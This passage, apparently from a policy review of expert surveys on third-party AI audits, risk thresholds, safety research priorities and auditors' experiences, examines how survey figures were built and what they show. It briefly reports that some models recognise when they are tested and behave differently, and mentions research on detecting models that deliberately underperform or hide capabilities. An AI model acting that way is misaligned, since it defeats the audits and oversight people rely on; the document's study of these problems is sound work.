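A place in the top ten is still a rather weak expression of priority, because the percentages count every choice equally. The 64 per cent for audits would include both a respondent who thought them the best measure and one who added them to fill tenth place. Respondents also had no budget to work within, so an audit that takes a specialist team three months took up one choice, the same as a short form for reporting incidents.

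### The finding that 98 per cent thought audits feasible

For each measure and each risk, respondents chose an answer about effectiveness, and "not feasible" was one of the options. The survey had no separate question on whether audits were feasible. "Not feasible" made up 2.3 per cent of the answers on audits, and the figure of 98 per cent is the remaining 97.7 per cent, rounded.

Everyone who chose any other answer therefore counts as thinking audits feasible. The 98 per cent would include anyone who strongly disagreed that audits would work or who answered "I don't know".

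The 2.3 per cent also seems to be a share of answers, not of experts. One person out of 76 is 1.3 per cent and two are 2.6 per cent, so no whole number of people gives 2.3. Seven answers out of 304 does, and 304 is the total if 76 people each rated audits against four risks. Those seven "not feasible" answers could have come from as few as two people or as many as seven, so between 3 and 9 per cent of respondents would have called audits infeasible for at least one risk. That is still a small minority, but it is slightly inaccurate to say "98 per cent of experts".

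Uuk and colleagues defined feasibility only as technical feasibility. They also told respondents to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that someone competent oversaw it. These instructions were sensible for a study of effectiveness, because without them one respondent might have rated a serious audit under a strict regulator while another rated a superficial audit that the company had paid for. The average would then have mixed opinions about audits with guesses about politics.

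But the instructions also remove most of the reasons why an audit might not be feasible. Respondents must assume that the law leaves companies no choice, that a capable team does the audit, and that oversight is competent. A researcher who believes that no company would let outsiders test an unreleased model for long enough would therefore still rate the audit as effective. Respondents who think that only a few teams in the world could do the work, or who expect the responsible agency to lack staff and computers, also have no reason to choose "not feasible", even though they might believe that large-scale audits are years away.

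The option also fits poorly with the instructions. To choose it, respondents had to imagine companies carrying out an audit well and then say that it was technically impossible. They could choose only one answer, so they also could not rate how effective the audit would be. Someone who thought audits difficult but very valuable would naturally choose "agree". Respondents could not say that audits were feasible for small models but not for large ones, or possible in six months but not in the two weeks before a launch.

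Almost every measure on the list passed this test, and even the lowest-rated scored 91 per cent or more. "Not feasible" made up 2.7 per cent of the answers on external assessment of testing procedures and 1.3 per cent for each of the access measures. The difference between the easiest and the hardest kind of scrutiny is therefore about four answers out of roughly 300, which is too small to show that experts thought access was easier to arrange than audits.

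Very few respondents chose "not feasible" for third-party audits, even for democratic processes, where doubts about audits were greatest. If many specialists had believed that frontier models were too complex for outsiders to assess, more would surely have chosen it. A legislator can fairly cite the survey as evidence that, in 2024, a varied group of specialists saw no absolute technical barrier to third-party audits. The survey doesn't show what an audit would cost, how many auditors there are, what companies would agree to or how long the work would take. A law, such as the one Illinois has now passed, can supply one of the conditions that respondents had to assume, but it can't ensure that the audits are good.

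### What respondents wrote about audits

The written comments in the study's appendix reveal more about feasibility than the 98 per cent figure, because respondents could use them to question what they had been told to assume. The comments show what the objections were but are a poor guide to how common each one was, since people with a complaint have more reason to comment.

One objection was that auditors had no standard methods. If two firms audit the same model with different tests, one may pass it and the other fail it, and a company could learn to hire the more lenient firm. The 2023 workshop had raised much the same problem. Standard tests would make results comparable but would not ensure that those results predict what happens after release. Computer Weekly reported that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation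 gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk.

Respondents also raised concerns about auditors' independence. An audit firm that depends on a few large AI companies for its income has a reason not to upset them, and those companies also decide what the firm gets to see. A respondent could therefore rate audits as highly effective because a well-run audit would reduce CBRN risks, and still expect real audits to be too lenient to find much.

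Others doubted that auditors would have enough expertise. To judge whether a model could help with a biological weapon, an auditor needs to know both biology and how to draw out the model's full capabilities. People with both skills are rare, and AI companies can usually pay them more than an audit firm can. A weak auditor may do more harm than no auditor if a company or government stops looking for risks because of a clean report.

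These concerns remained in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues called for independent auditors, more expertise and a standard process.

Meanwhile, auditing has become technically harder. Some models can now tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. An auditor can still run every test, so the audit remains feasible in the sense that Uuk and colleagues used. But if a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, a good result may reveal little about how it will behave once customers have it. Specialists who rated audits in 2024 may have given this possibility little weight, and they might rate both effectiveness and feasibility differently today.

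## Two surveys on what auditors would test: risk thresholds and research priorities

Some of the specialists who rated audits in 2024 complained that auditors had no standard methods. Auditors also need to know which test results count as failures. Two other surveys, run between September 2024 and March 2025, cover these gaps, though neither was mainly about audits. In one, 166 experts judged statements about thresholds, the points at which a company has to do more about a risk. They agreed strongly that outsiders should be able to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, but had no settled view on how to set one. In the other, 53 specialists rated areas of safety research, and tests for dangerous capabilities came near the top. Several of the leading areas had only three or four raters each, and research on auditing itself had too few to get a score.

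### What a threshold is

A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, above which extra precautions become necessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports on a meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation) held at the AI Action Summit. It compares a threshold to the number of hot days that make a heatwave. The US aviation regulator sets a much more exact limit, one in a billion per flight-hour, for failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. Participants doubted that anyone could soon set such a figure for frontier AI, which changes constantly, has many uses and has little history of accidents to learn from.

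The 2024 survey defined four types of threshold:

- A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. An invented example is a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model contributes to a thousand deaths.
- A capability threshold describes what a model can do and which precautions would then be adequate. One of Anthropic's, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
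- A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the precautions, such as a model's ability to copy itself without human approval.
- A training compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the Illinois text.

An auditor can check a compute threshold from company records. To check a capability threshold, the auditor has to test the model and judge its safeguards. For a risk threshold, the auditor would also have to estimate how many people might misuse the model and how often they would succeed.

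### How the thresholds survey worked

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale, from -2 to 2, as the 2023 survey, which also had Jonas Schuett as lead author. The team invited 268 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 (44 per cent) took part.

Participants were more evenly spread across sectors than in the earlier surveys. Of those who stated a sector, 26 per cent were from academia, 24 per cent from the public sector, 22 per cent from the private sector and 21 per cent from civil society. The named participants include people from IBM and the accounting firm PwC, so the private-sector figure is not the share who worked at frontier AI companies.

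The questionnaire had 98 statements, all optional. About 160 people rated each of the opening statements and about 113 each of the closing ones, so the later results come from the people who kept answering. The questionnaire had no statement on whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have implied that they are, and some respondents questioned this in the comment boxes.

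### Who should set thresholds and who should check them

Of the 98 statements, the one with the highest mean (1.56) was that thresholds should be "verifiable by external actors". In the questionnaire, this meant giving outsiders the information they need to check whether a model has exceeded a threshold, so the statement is about access. The questionnaire didn't specify whether that information meant a summary of test results or the model's weights, and Schuett and colleagues write that it remains unclear what outsiders would need.

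The table gives the mean ratings for who should set thresholds and who should check them, in shortened wording.

| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| **Who should set thresholds** | |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
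| AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| **Who should check whether a model exceeds them** | |
| Accredited third parties | 1.28 |
| State actors | 0.89 |
| AI companies, assessing themselves | 0.79 |
| Third-party auditors, accredited or not | 0.46 |

Experts firmly rejected companies setting their own thresholds but mildly supported self-assessment. The wording explains part of the difference. The statement about setting thresholds used the word "solely", whereas respondents could support self-assessment alongside an outside check. Experts were also very worried about conflicts of interest. The statement that these can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest mean in the survey (1.54), and the statement that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold had a mean of 1.44.

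The result most relevant to audit law is the gap between the scores for accredited third parties (1.28) and for auditors "unaccredited or accredited" (0.46). To close it, roughly 90 of the 114 or so respondents would have had to rate the second statement one step higher. That statement is poorly worded because it also covers accredited auditors, but many respondents presumably read it as letting anyone do the job. It was among the five most disputed statements in the survey. The paper's summary chart has three question titles in the wrong places, so these answers appear under "What mitigations would be adequate?"

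The proposed audits only partly match these preferences. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would check a company against its own safety framework, so the company would write much of the standard, which is the option experts liked least. The bill would also have a government-licensed body review the largest developers, which is closer to what experts wanted.

### Where the experts disagreed

Schuett and colleagues measured disagreement by standard deviation, or how widely answers spread around the mean. The most disputed statement, that some thresholds should use training compute, had a standard deviation of 0.97. Even this disagreement was fairly mild, since a sample split evenly between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" would have a standard deviation of 1.

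The mean for that statement was 0.28. Respondents agreed more strongly (1.20) that compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. They moderately supported (0.68) using compute to pick out models for closer examination, which is roughly how the Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act use it.

Respondents also showed little enthusiasm for quantitative thresholds. The statement that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as ranges, averaged 0.62, and 32 per cent of respondents were neutral, the highest share for any statement. This conflicts with the demand for outside checks, because if a policy refers to "significant" help with a weapon, two competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts from identical test results. A numerical threshold would make their verdicts agree, but perhaps only by hiding the guesswork behind the number. Respondents agreed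 that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that existing model tests are too limited (1.21).

The experts were also unsure how much a company should have to do after a bad result. They wanted the company to examine a model further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). They also favoured pausing development and release if a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company has no adequate safeguards, though less strongly (0.83). The mean response was exactly zero to a statement that there should not be a strict rule, such as a ban on releasing any model above a risk threshold, because current risk estimates are unreliable. Experts who disagreed with it may have trusted the estimates, or wanted a strict rule despite doubting them.

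Private-sector respondents differed most from the others on using compute to identify models that need scrutiny. They leaned slightly against it (-0.17), while the others leaned in favour (0.79). They were also less worried about the limits of existing tests (0.67 versus 1.45) and less supportive of companies notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 versus 1.33).

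These differences probably come from far fewer people than the paper's headline figure. Every private-sector mean in the comparison is a multiple of 1/12, and every mean for the other respondents is a multiple of 1/33, so the researchers seem to have compared only 12 people from the private sector with 33 others, perhaps those who gave an opinion on every statement. As in the 2023 survey, some of the gaps between sectors may be due to chance.

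### How the public consultation differed

Alongside the survey, the OECD ran an online consultation from 26 July to 1 October 2024. Anyone could answer its six open questions, but the 45 people who did were not a representative sample of the public. The published lists of names show that at least four people took part in both exercises, including Yoshua Bengio and the compute specialist Lennart Heim, although the paper counts only three.

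The survey asked people whether they agreed with given statements, and the one on accredited checks scored 1.28. In the consultation, participants had to raise points themselves, and two analysts counted how many raised each one. Only five of the 45 suggested compulsory third-party evaluation, through licensing or certification, for models above a threshold. Continuous monitoring and testing came up 15 times, and accountability and liability 13 times. The other 40 participants may well have supported outside evaluation without thinking to mention it.

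The two exercises agreed on compute thresholds. Twenty-six consultation participants wanted them only as a complement to other kinds, and three thought they would be enough by themselves. The consultation produced more ideas for thresholds unrelated to a model's properties, and 14 people mentioned where a system operates or how many people use it. An auditor who tests a model before release could not fully check such a threshold.

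### Thresholds since the survey

In 2024, experts most wanted outside verification, but companies' risk thresholds still make it difficult. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) found that nobody had yet issued an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues compared the three main companies' published policies and found large differences in scope and precision. Companies also often rely on private tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat.

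Cyberattacks show the problem for an auditor. One of OpenAI's thresholds depends on what a model can do, such as automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a threshold category in its February 2026 policy, though it continued to test for them. An auditor might therefore find from one set of test results that a model had crossed OpenAI's threshold, but still need an estimate of real-world harm to apply Google DeepMind's, and have no Anthropic threshold to apply.

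Anterola and colleagues propose translating such wording into expected harm, which is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2 per cent success rate and $500,000 of damage per success give an expected harm of $10 million a year. If a model raised the success rate to 3 per cent, expected harm would rise by $5 million a year, which an auditor could compare with an agreed limit. The inputs are hard to estimate. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues had to choose many of the values themselves as illustrations, and for biological weapons they judged the public evidence too limited to support any figure.

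### The survey of research priorities

A threshold is useful only if someone can measure how close a model is to it. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked which technical research, including research on the methods auditors would use, would most improve the safety of AI systems. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 (about 10 per cent) responded between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025.

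The questionnaire listed 105 research areas in 20 categories. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 on two statements:

- Importance was agreement that solving the area's main problems, and applying the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability was agreement that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

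O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The table shows the top six areas, the bottom three and several others that matter to auditors, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
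| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for persuasion, deception, scheming and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring and oversight of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
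| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |
| 49 | Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 3.57 (7) | 3.50 (6) | 12.50 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 |
| 60 | Analysis of features and circuits inside models | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
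| 74 | Why very large networks can still generalise well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

IAPS's *Expert Survey*, a short summary by the think tank where several of the researchers work, reports that six of the top ten areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities. That count is right only if "evaluations of dangerous capabilities" includes the search for hidden capabilities, tests of how several AI systems behave together, and estimates of the cyber threat from advanced models, as well as tests for weapons, deception and cyber capabilities.

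The best-supported result for auditors is the high rating for detecting hidden capabilities. Sixteen people rated this area, more than any other in the top ten, and their answers varied very little. This research tries to find out whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test or has an ability that nobody thought to look for. An auditor who can't rule out either has little reason to trust a reassuring result. Monitoring of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, also scored high, and its nine raters agreed closely.

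Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a model. An auditor with white-box access could use it to look for signs of deception that the model's replies don't reveal. Experts rated validation of existing methods well above further analysis of internal features and circuits. That order makes sense for audits, since an auditor can't rely on an internal warning sign until someone has shown that it is accurate. Feature and circuit analysis scored low overall, but experts disagreed sharply about it. Its seven importance ratings had a variance of 2.95, while five ratings of 1 and five of 5 would give about 4.4 by the same formula.

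Formal verification and hardware verification scored lower. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property, which is far more demanding than checking a company's claim against its records. Hardware verification is closer to ordinary auditing because chips would keep tamper-resistant logs that an outsider could trust. Both were among the more disputed areas or had middling scores, and experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much in formal verification.

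### What three raters can do to a ranking

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, about five per area on average. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 18.42 and its rank from first to sixth. Sixteen people rated the importance of hidden capabilities, so lowering one of their ratings by two points would have reduced its promise score by only about half a point.

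Different people also rated different areas. Someone who rated only the mathematics of training never had to compare it with weapons tests, and strict raters can lower an area's score as easily as a real lack of promise can. The three lowest-rated areas all belong to one category and had three raters each, possibly the same three people. Theory quite plausibly does less than testing to prevent disasters soon, but the survey is only slight evidence for this.

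Recruitment may also have raised the areas' ratings. O'Brien and colleagues first invited researchers whose papers served as examples of each area, so some respondents were probably rating their own research. The survey was anonymous, so there is no way to check how often this happened.

### How the promise score is calculated

Suppose two people rate an area. One gives it 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and the other gives it 1 for importance and 5 for tractability. The mean is 3 on both scales, so multiplying the means gives 9. If we instead multiply each person's two ratings first, both products are 5, so their average is also 5.

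O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the means, so this area would score 9 even though neither person thought it promising. It would also score 9 if both people gave it 3 and 3, or if one gave it 5 and 5 and the other gave it 1 and 1. In that last case, the average of their individual products would be 13.

The two methods differ by the covariance of the ratings, which measures whether the people who consider an area important also tend to consider it tractable:

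average of the products = product of the means + covariance

In the first example the covariance is -4, and 9 - 4 = 5. The published tables don't show which importance and tractability ratings came from the same person, so readers can't recalculate the ranking by the other method. For some areas, even the researchers couldn't have included every rater, because some people answered only one of the two questions.

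Because the scores are multiplied, the ranking also depends on where the scale starts. Numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 would put evaluation methods, now 14th, ahead of research on how language models reason, now 12th. The order of areas with such close scores means very little.

### The missing score for auditing research

O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 of the 105 areas because fewer than three people had rated their importance or tractability. The 29 included all four areas in the accountability category. One of these was "auditing mechanisms", which covered automated tools for auditors, secure ways to give them sensitive data, and systems that keep continuous records of a model's behaviour. The 29 also included tests of whether AI can carry out AI research, although Anterola and colleagues say this is one of the three risks the main companies track.

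A missing score does not mean that respondents gave a low rating. Perhaps too few people who knew about auditing answered the survey. Most of those who described their background worked in machine learning or computer science, and only 7 per cent named public policy or governance as their main field.

A newer study partly fills the gap. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had 14 experts at a workshop rate the importance of security projects, then asked seven others how much effort each would take. Of 68 projects, developing protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance. It was not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, although specifications for rigorous red teaming ranked second there.

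Their formula divides a project's importance by the effort it needs and by the number of existing efforts plus one. Auditing protocols could therefore have missed the top ten because they are hard to develop or because other groups are already working on them, and the second reason would not count against audits. The importance score converts a rating of 3 to 1 point, a 4 to 10 and a 5 to 100, so a few enthusiasts can outweigh broad approval. If all 14 experts gave a project a 4, it would score 10, while two 5s and twelve 3s would score about 15. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells audits to AI developers. The paper discloses this conflict, and independent reviewers considered it when they examined the method.

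Two other recent lists of priorities don't include expert ratings of feasibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gathers points of broad agreement through rounds of feedback, without a rating survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' ratings of how severe various risks are, but not of how feasible or effective the remedies would be.

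### Why tractable research is not a feasible audit

To measure tractability, O'Brien and colleagues asked experts what another $10 million would achieve in two years. Feasibility is different, because an audit is feasible if someone can carry it out with the methods, access and staff available when it is due. Research can be very tractable because a field is young and easy improvements remain, but auditors should be careful about relying on research at that stage. The high tractability score for deception tests (4.25) means that experts expected progress, not that the tests already worked.

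Auditors can also check some areas where research progress is hard. Research on controlling access to model weights had one of the highest scores for importance (4.75) and one of the lowest for tractability (2.75). Experts doubted that $10 million would buy much progress towards new protections, perhaps because such work needs more money and time. Yet an auditor could check this year which employees can copy the weights, whether former staff still have working passwords and whether anyone reads the access logs. The audit would require the company's cooperation or a law that compels it, but no research breakthrough.

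Even successful research may not help auditors immediately. For example, a university team could develop a good test for hidden capabilities on an open-weight model. To use it in an audit of an unreleased model, someone would still have to obtain white-box access, adapt the test, train people to run it and decide how much hidden capability is too much.

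## What people who carry out AI audits report

Most of the experts surveyed so far recommend audits, rate them or develop methods that auditors could use. In surveys and interviews, people who carry out audits are no less keen on them, but they describe companies that refuse to take part, withhold data and ignore the results.

The main survey of AI auditors dates from 2021. Most of the auditors it covered examined narrower systems than frontier AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and looked mainly for bias and similar harms. Their accounts of dealing with companies apply to frontier AI better than their methods do.

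### A survey from before ChatGPT

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations who did AI audits or closely related work. They interviewed ten leading figures from the field, then sent a survey to the people on the list. The survey ran from 23 September to 29 October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Only 57 of the 438 (13 per cent) answered. Another 95 people responded through links shared on social media and in the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI.

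Of the 152 respondents, 56 had personally worked on an audit, and 34 of those 56 were in the United States. Many of the other 96 were researchers or advocates.

AI auditors use "third-party" more strictly than the policy surveys do. A first-party auditor works for the company, a second-party auditor is a contractor, and a third-party auditor, such as a journalist, has no contract with the company. By that definition, the "third-party model audits" that experts in 2023 wanted companies to commission are second-party audits. The survey covered 56 auditors, including 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors. Some had more than one role, and at least 17 named none of the three.

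### What the auditors examined

The table gives the share of 46 auditors who examined each part of a system.

| What the auditor examined | Share |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness | 78% |
| Quality of the training data | 78% |
| Real-world outcomes | 74% |
| Compliance with laws and regulations | 65% |
| Security, privacy and consent | 59% |
| The company's working environment and engineering process | 52% |
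| Ways for people to report harm or appeal against a decision | 52% |

The four methods auditors used most in 2021 were all quantitative, such as measuring a system's accuracy separately for different groups of people. Fewer than 40 per cent of auditors tested how well a system withstands deliberate misuse, and 24 per cent looked at protection for whistleblowers. Those priorities are sensible for a hiring tool, but deliberate misuse is one of the main things an audit of a frontier model has to test, and a governance audit of a frontier developer could well cover whistleblower protection.

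Only 7 per cent of the auditors surveyed used a standardised framework and set of tools, and most built their own. Reid Blackman, who ran the consultancy Virtue, said in an interview that one reason is that ready-made tools offer several mathematical definitions of fairness. No system can satisfy them all at once, so somebody has to decide which one suits the case.

### The barriers they named

The auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of doing an audit as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees attributed the unwillingness to fear of liability. If a company has never checked whether its model discriminates, its lawyers can plead ignorance, but once an auditor finds a problem, the company has to fix it or explain why it didn't. Participants in the 2023 workshop had the same worry about frontier AI companies.

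The survey also asked what auditors needed and did not have. This table shows the answers of 43 auditors.

| Unmet need | Share |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the company to address problems within a set time | 65% |
| Power to require changes before deployment | 53% |
| Power to require changes to engineering practices | 51% |
| Access to reports of harm after deployment | 42% |
| Access to the system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
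| Ability to publish a report | 37% |
| Ability to write an internal report | 37% |
| Access to people who use the system or will use it | 35% |
| Access to technical inputs | 35% |
| Access to the people who build or deploy the system | 23% |

The top three needs all concern what happens after an auditor finds a problem. Eighty per cent of auditors had recommended changes that the company did not make, although some of them may have had only one recommendation ignored out of many.

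Lack of access ranks lower in the table, but the survey probably understates how serious a barrier it is, because the question went only to people who had carried out an audit. Anyone whom every company had turned away would have counted as a non-auditor and not seen the question.

Access also depended on the auditor's position. Fifty-eight per cent of contractors and 50 per cent of independents lacked the necessary data or technical access, while no internal auditors did. These groups were tiny, and the whole survey included only 11 independents, so 50 per cent means five people at most.

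### Which rules they wanted

All 152 respondents ranked 13 regulatory proposals by priority, which experts in the 2023 survey were not asked to do. A law requiring audits ranked first, followed by a duty to tell people when an automated system is making decisions about them, and then systematic reporting of harm.

There was less agreement on the details:

- On compulsory audits, 95 per cent were in favour, but 53 per cent wanted them only for high-stakes systems and 42 per cent for all AI systems.
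- On compulsory disclosure of results, 82 per cent were in favour. Of all respondents, 42 per cent wanted the full code, methods and outcomes, and 39 per cent only the key figures.
- On the legal meaning of "audit", 47 per cent wanted regulation to define it explicitly and 53 per cent preferred standards and guidelines.
- On oversight, 73 per cent preferred several specialised regulators to one central body.
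- On biased tools or data from an outside supplier, 86 per cent held both the supplier and its client responsible.

Frontier AI would count as high-stakes under almost any definition, so the dispute over scope matters little here. The dispute over disclosure matters much more, because another expert could not check an audit from a few key figures alone.

At one point the paper describes the 95 per cent as agreement among AI auditors, but its chart gives the figure for all 152 respondents, nearly two-thirds of whom had never worked on an audit. Auditors also have a financial interest in compulsory audits. This can't explain the whole result, since so many respondents were not auditors, but people on a campaign group's mailing list were always likely to favour regulation.

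Formal accreditation of auditors was among the three lowest-ranked of the 13 proposals, and 75 people put it last. Costanza-Chock and colleagues suggest that accreditation could become a rubber stamp, or shut out journalists and community groups who are good at exposing harm. They still recommend considering it, and acknowledge that auditors disagree. But experts in the later survey on thresholds clearly wanted outside checkers to be accredited. A low rank does not necessarily mean opposition, but people who do audits seem to see a drawback in accreditation that policy specialists see less often.

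Auditors may now be more supportive of accreditation and certification. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked in AI assurance (a broader term that includes audits), model evaluation, standards or training. Interviewees supported calls for accreditation and certification, but disagreed about who should provide them and warned that a certificate might not improve the work. They agreed that the job requires technical and legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, but not on how much of each. This is only weak evidence of a change, because the sample was small and included a different mix of people from earlier research.

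California has passed laws on AI auditing even though auditors have not reached agreement. One, passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn official status as independent verifiers of AI, and a companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

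### What auditors valued and what they did

Auditors often called a practice important but gave little evidence of doing it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues emphasize this gap, but part of it comes from how they measured it.

Most auditors agreed that they should publish at least some of their results or documentation, but when the survey invited 43 of them to link to their audit process, only seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, said in an interview that clients "simply won't hire me" if publication is a condition. The true share of auditors who publish is probably higher, because the survey was anonymous and linking to their own audits would have identified them.

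Every auditor whom more than one survey respondent named among the best in the field had published at least one audit. The researchers conclude that publishing does not seem to reduce trust. A simpler explanation is that respondents could only judge work they had seen. Six respondents also named a group that included two of the paper's authors. One of their newsletters had advertised the survey, which may help explain this.

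The gap looks even wider for involving the people an AI system might harm. Nineteen of 46 auditors (41 per cent) called this critical, and two (4 per cent) linked to a method that showed such involvement. But only seven auditors linked to any documentation, so those two are better compared with seven than with 46.

About 74 per cent of auditors said they tested for fairness beyond the groups that the law protects. But when the survey listed particular groups, more than half of the auditors ticked only age, race or ethnicity, and sex. One interviewee, from the hiring company pymetrics, explained that very small groups give an auditor too little data. Frontier auditors have a similar problem with rare failures, because a thousand test questions may never trigger a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

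### Access, standards and legal risk

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 auditors and builders of audit tools in 27 sessions and catalogued 390 tools, including software, checklists and written guidance. Some interviewees may also have taken part in the 2021 survey, because Deborah Raji worked on both studies and the researchers found interviewees through their own networks.

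Nearly half of the tools (184) helped auditors find or manage standards, yet interviewees complained that they had no good standards. At least 75 of those tools were statements of principle, and 41 were self-assessment aids such as checklists. A principle that AI should be fair does not give an auditor anything to measure. One interviewee from a civil society group worried that legislators were adopting the language of audits before anyone had settled "What are we auditing for?"

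About a dozen tools gave auditors controlled access to a company's data or models, and for-profit companies had built three-quarters of them. Getting access to data was among the problems interviewees raised most often. Auditors often had to explain their plans before they were given access, which gives a company time to prepare. One interviewee said the people companies let in are usually those "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

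Some auditors gather data without the company's help, for example with fake user accounts or software that copies public pages. This can break a platform's terms of service. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising system with data that volunteers had donated. Auditors in the United States also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law with no clear exemption for public-interest research. One journalist wanted an exemption more than official access, because in their experience platforms always found a way to make that access useless.

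### Interviews about frontier evaluations

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to frontier auditing and one of the smallest. It draws on interviews with ten people from companies, nonprofits and government. At least four had designed, developed or written up evaluations, while others worked on policy, standards or support for evaluators.

The interviewees described a field that relies largely on reputation. Companies give outsiders access voluntarily, and people judge evaluators informally, from impressions of their earlier work. Commercial pressure to release a model quickly conflicts with the need for time to test it, and four interviewees said that guidance on timing would help. Policymakers are in theory among the main readers of evaluation reports, but they tend to skim them, so other evaluators get more use out of the reports. Most of these points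 came from two to four interviewees, and the others may have agreed, disagreed or not discussed them.

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 frontier evaluation reports, published between 2023 and early 2025, on how much they disclosed. Only seven of the 20 stated anything about the evaluators' access or resources. Only three disclosed anything about how the company had selected evaluators, their contracts or any conflicts of interest, and all three were AI developers' own reports. None of the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government AI institutes did, which is strange because outside evaluators presumably have the most to gain from showing that they are independent. Interviewees' reasons for omitting information included a lack of time and a belief that the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

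*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reports six experts' views on a procedure for outside assessment. Three had worked at large financial companies, two were lawyers at a car company and one was a director at a nonprofit. None came from a frontier AI company. After a ten-minute presentation, most told the procedure's designers that it was sound and usable, but people tend to be polite when giving feedback directly to designers.

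Their doubts are more informative. One of the lawyers could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment, because internal teams know the business better. The nonprofit director thought the procedure was less suited to general-purpose AI. Several participants mentioned the money and time it would take. The accounting firm PwC sponsors the research centre that funded the project, but the findings on demand are not favourable to the assurance business.

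The researchers also tried the procedure on two real systems, one that tagged business documents and one that helped a public agency allocate housing. They interviewed 11 people. Half of the procedure's purpose was to judge outcomes, but they did not collect the data, performance results or documentation needed to do so. They note that outsiders often find such material hard to get. The trials therefore mainly tested whether the interviews could reveal problems, which they did. For example, one employee said the document team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for".

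### Which findings carry over to frontier AI

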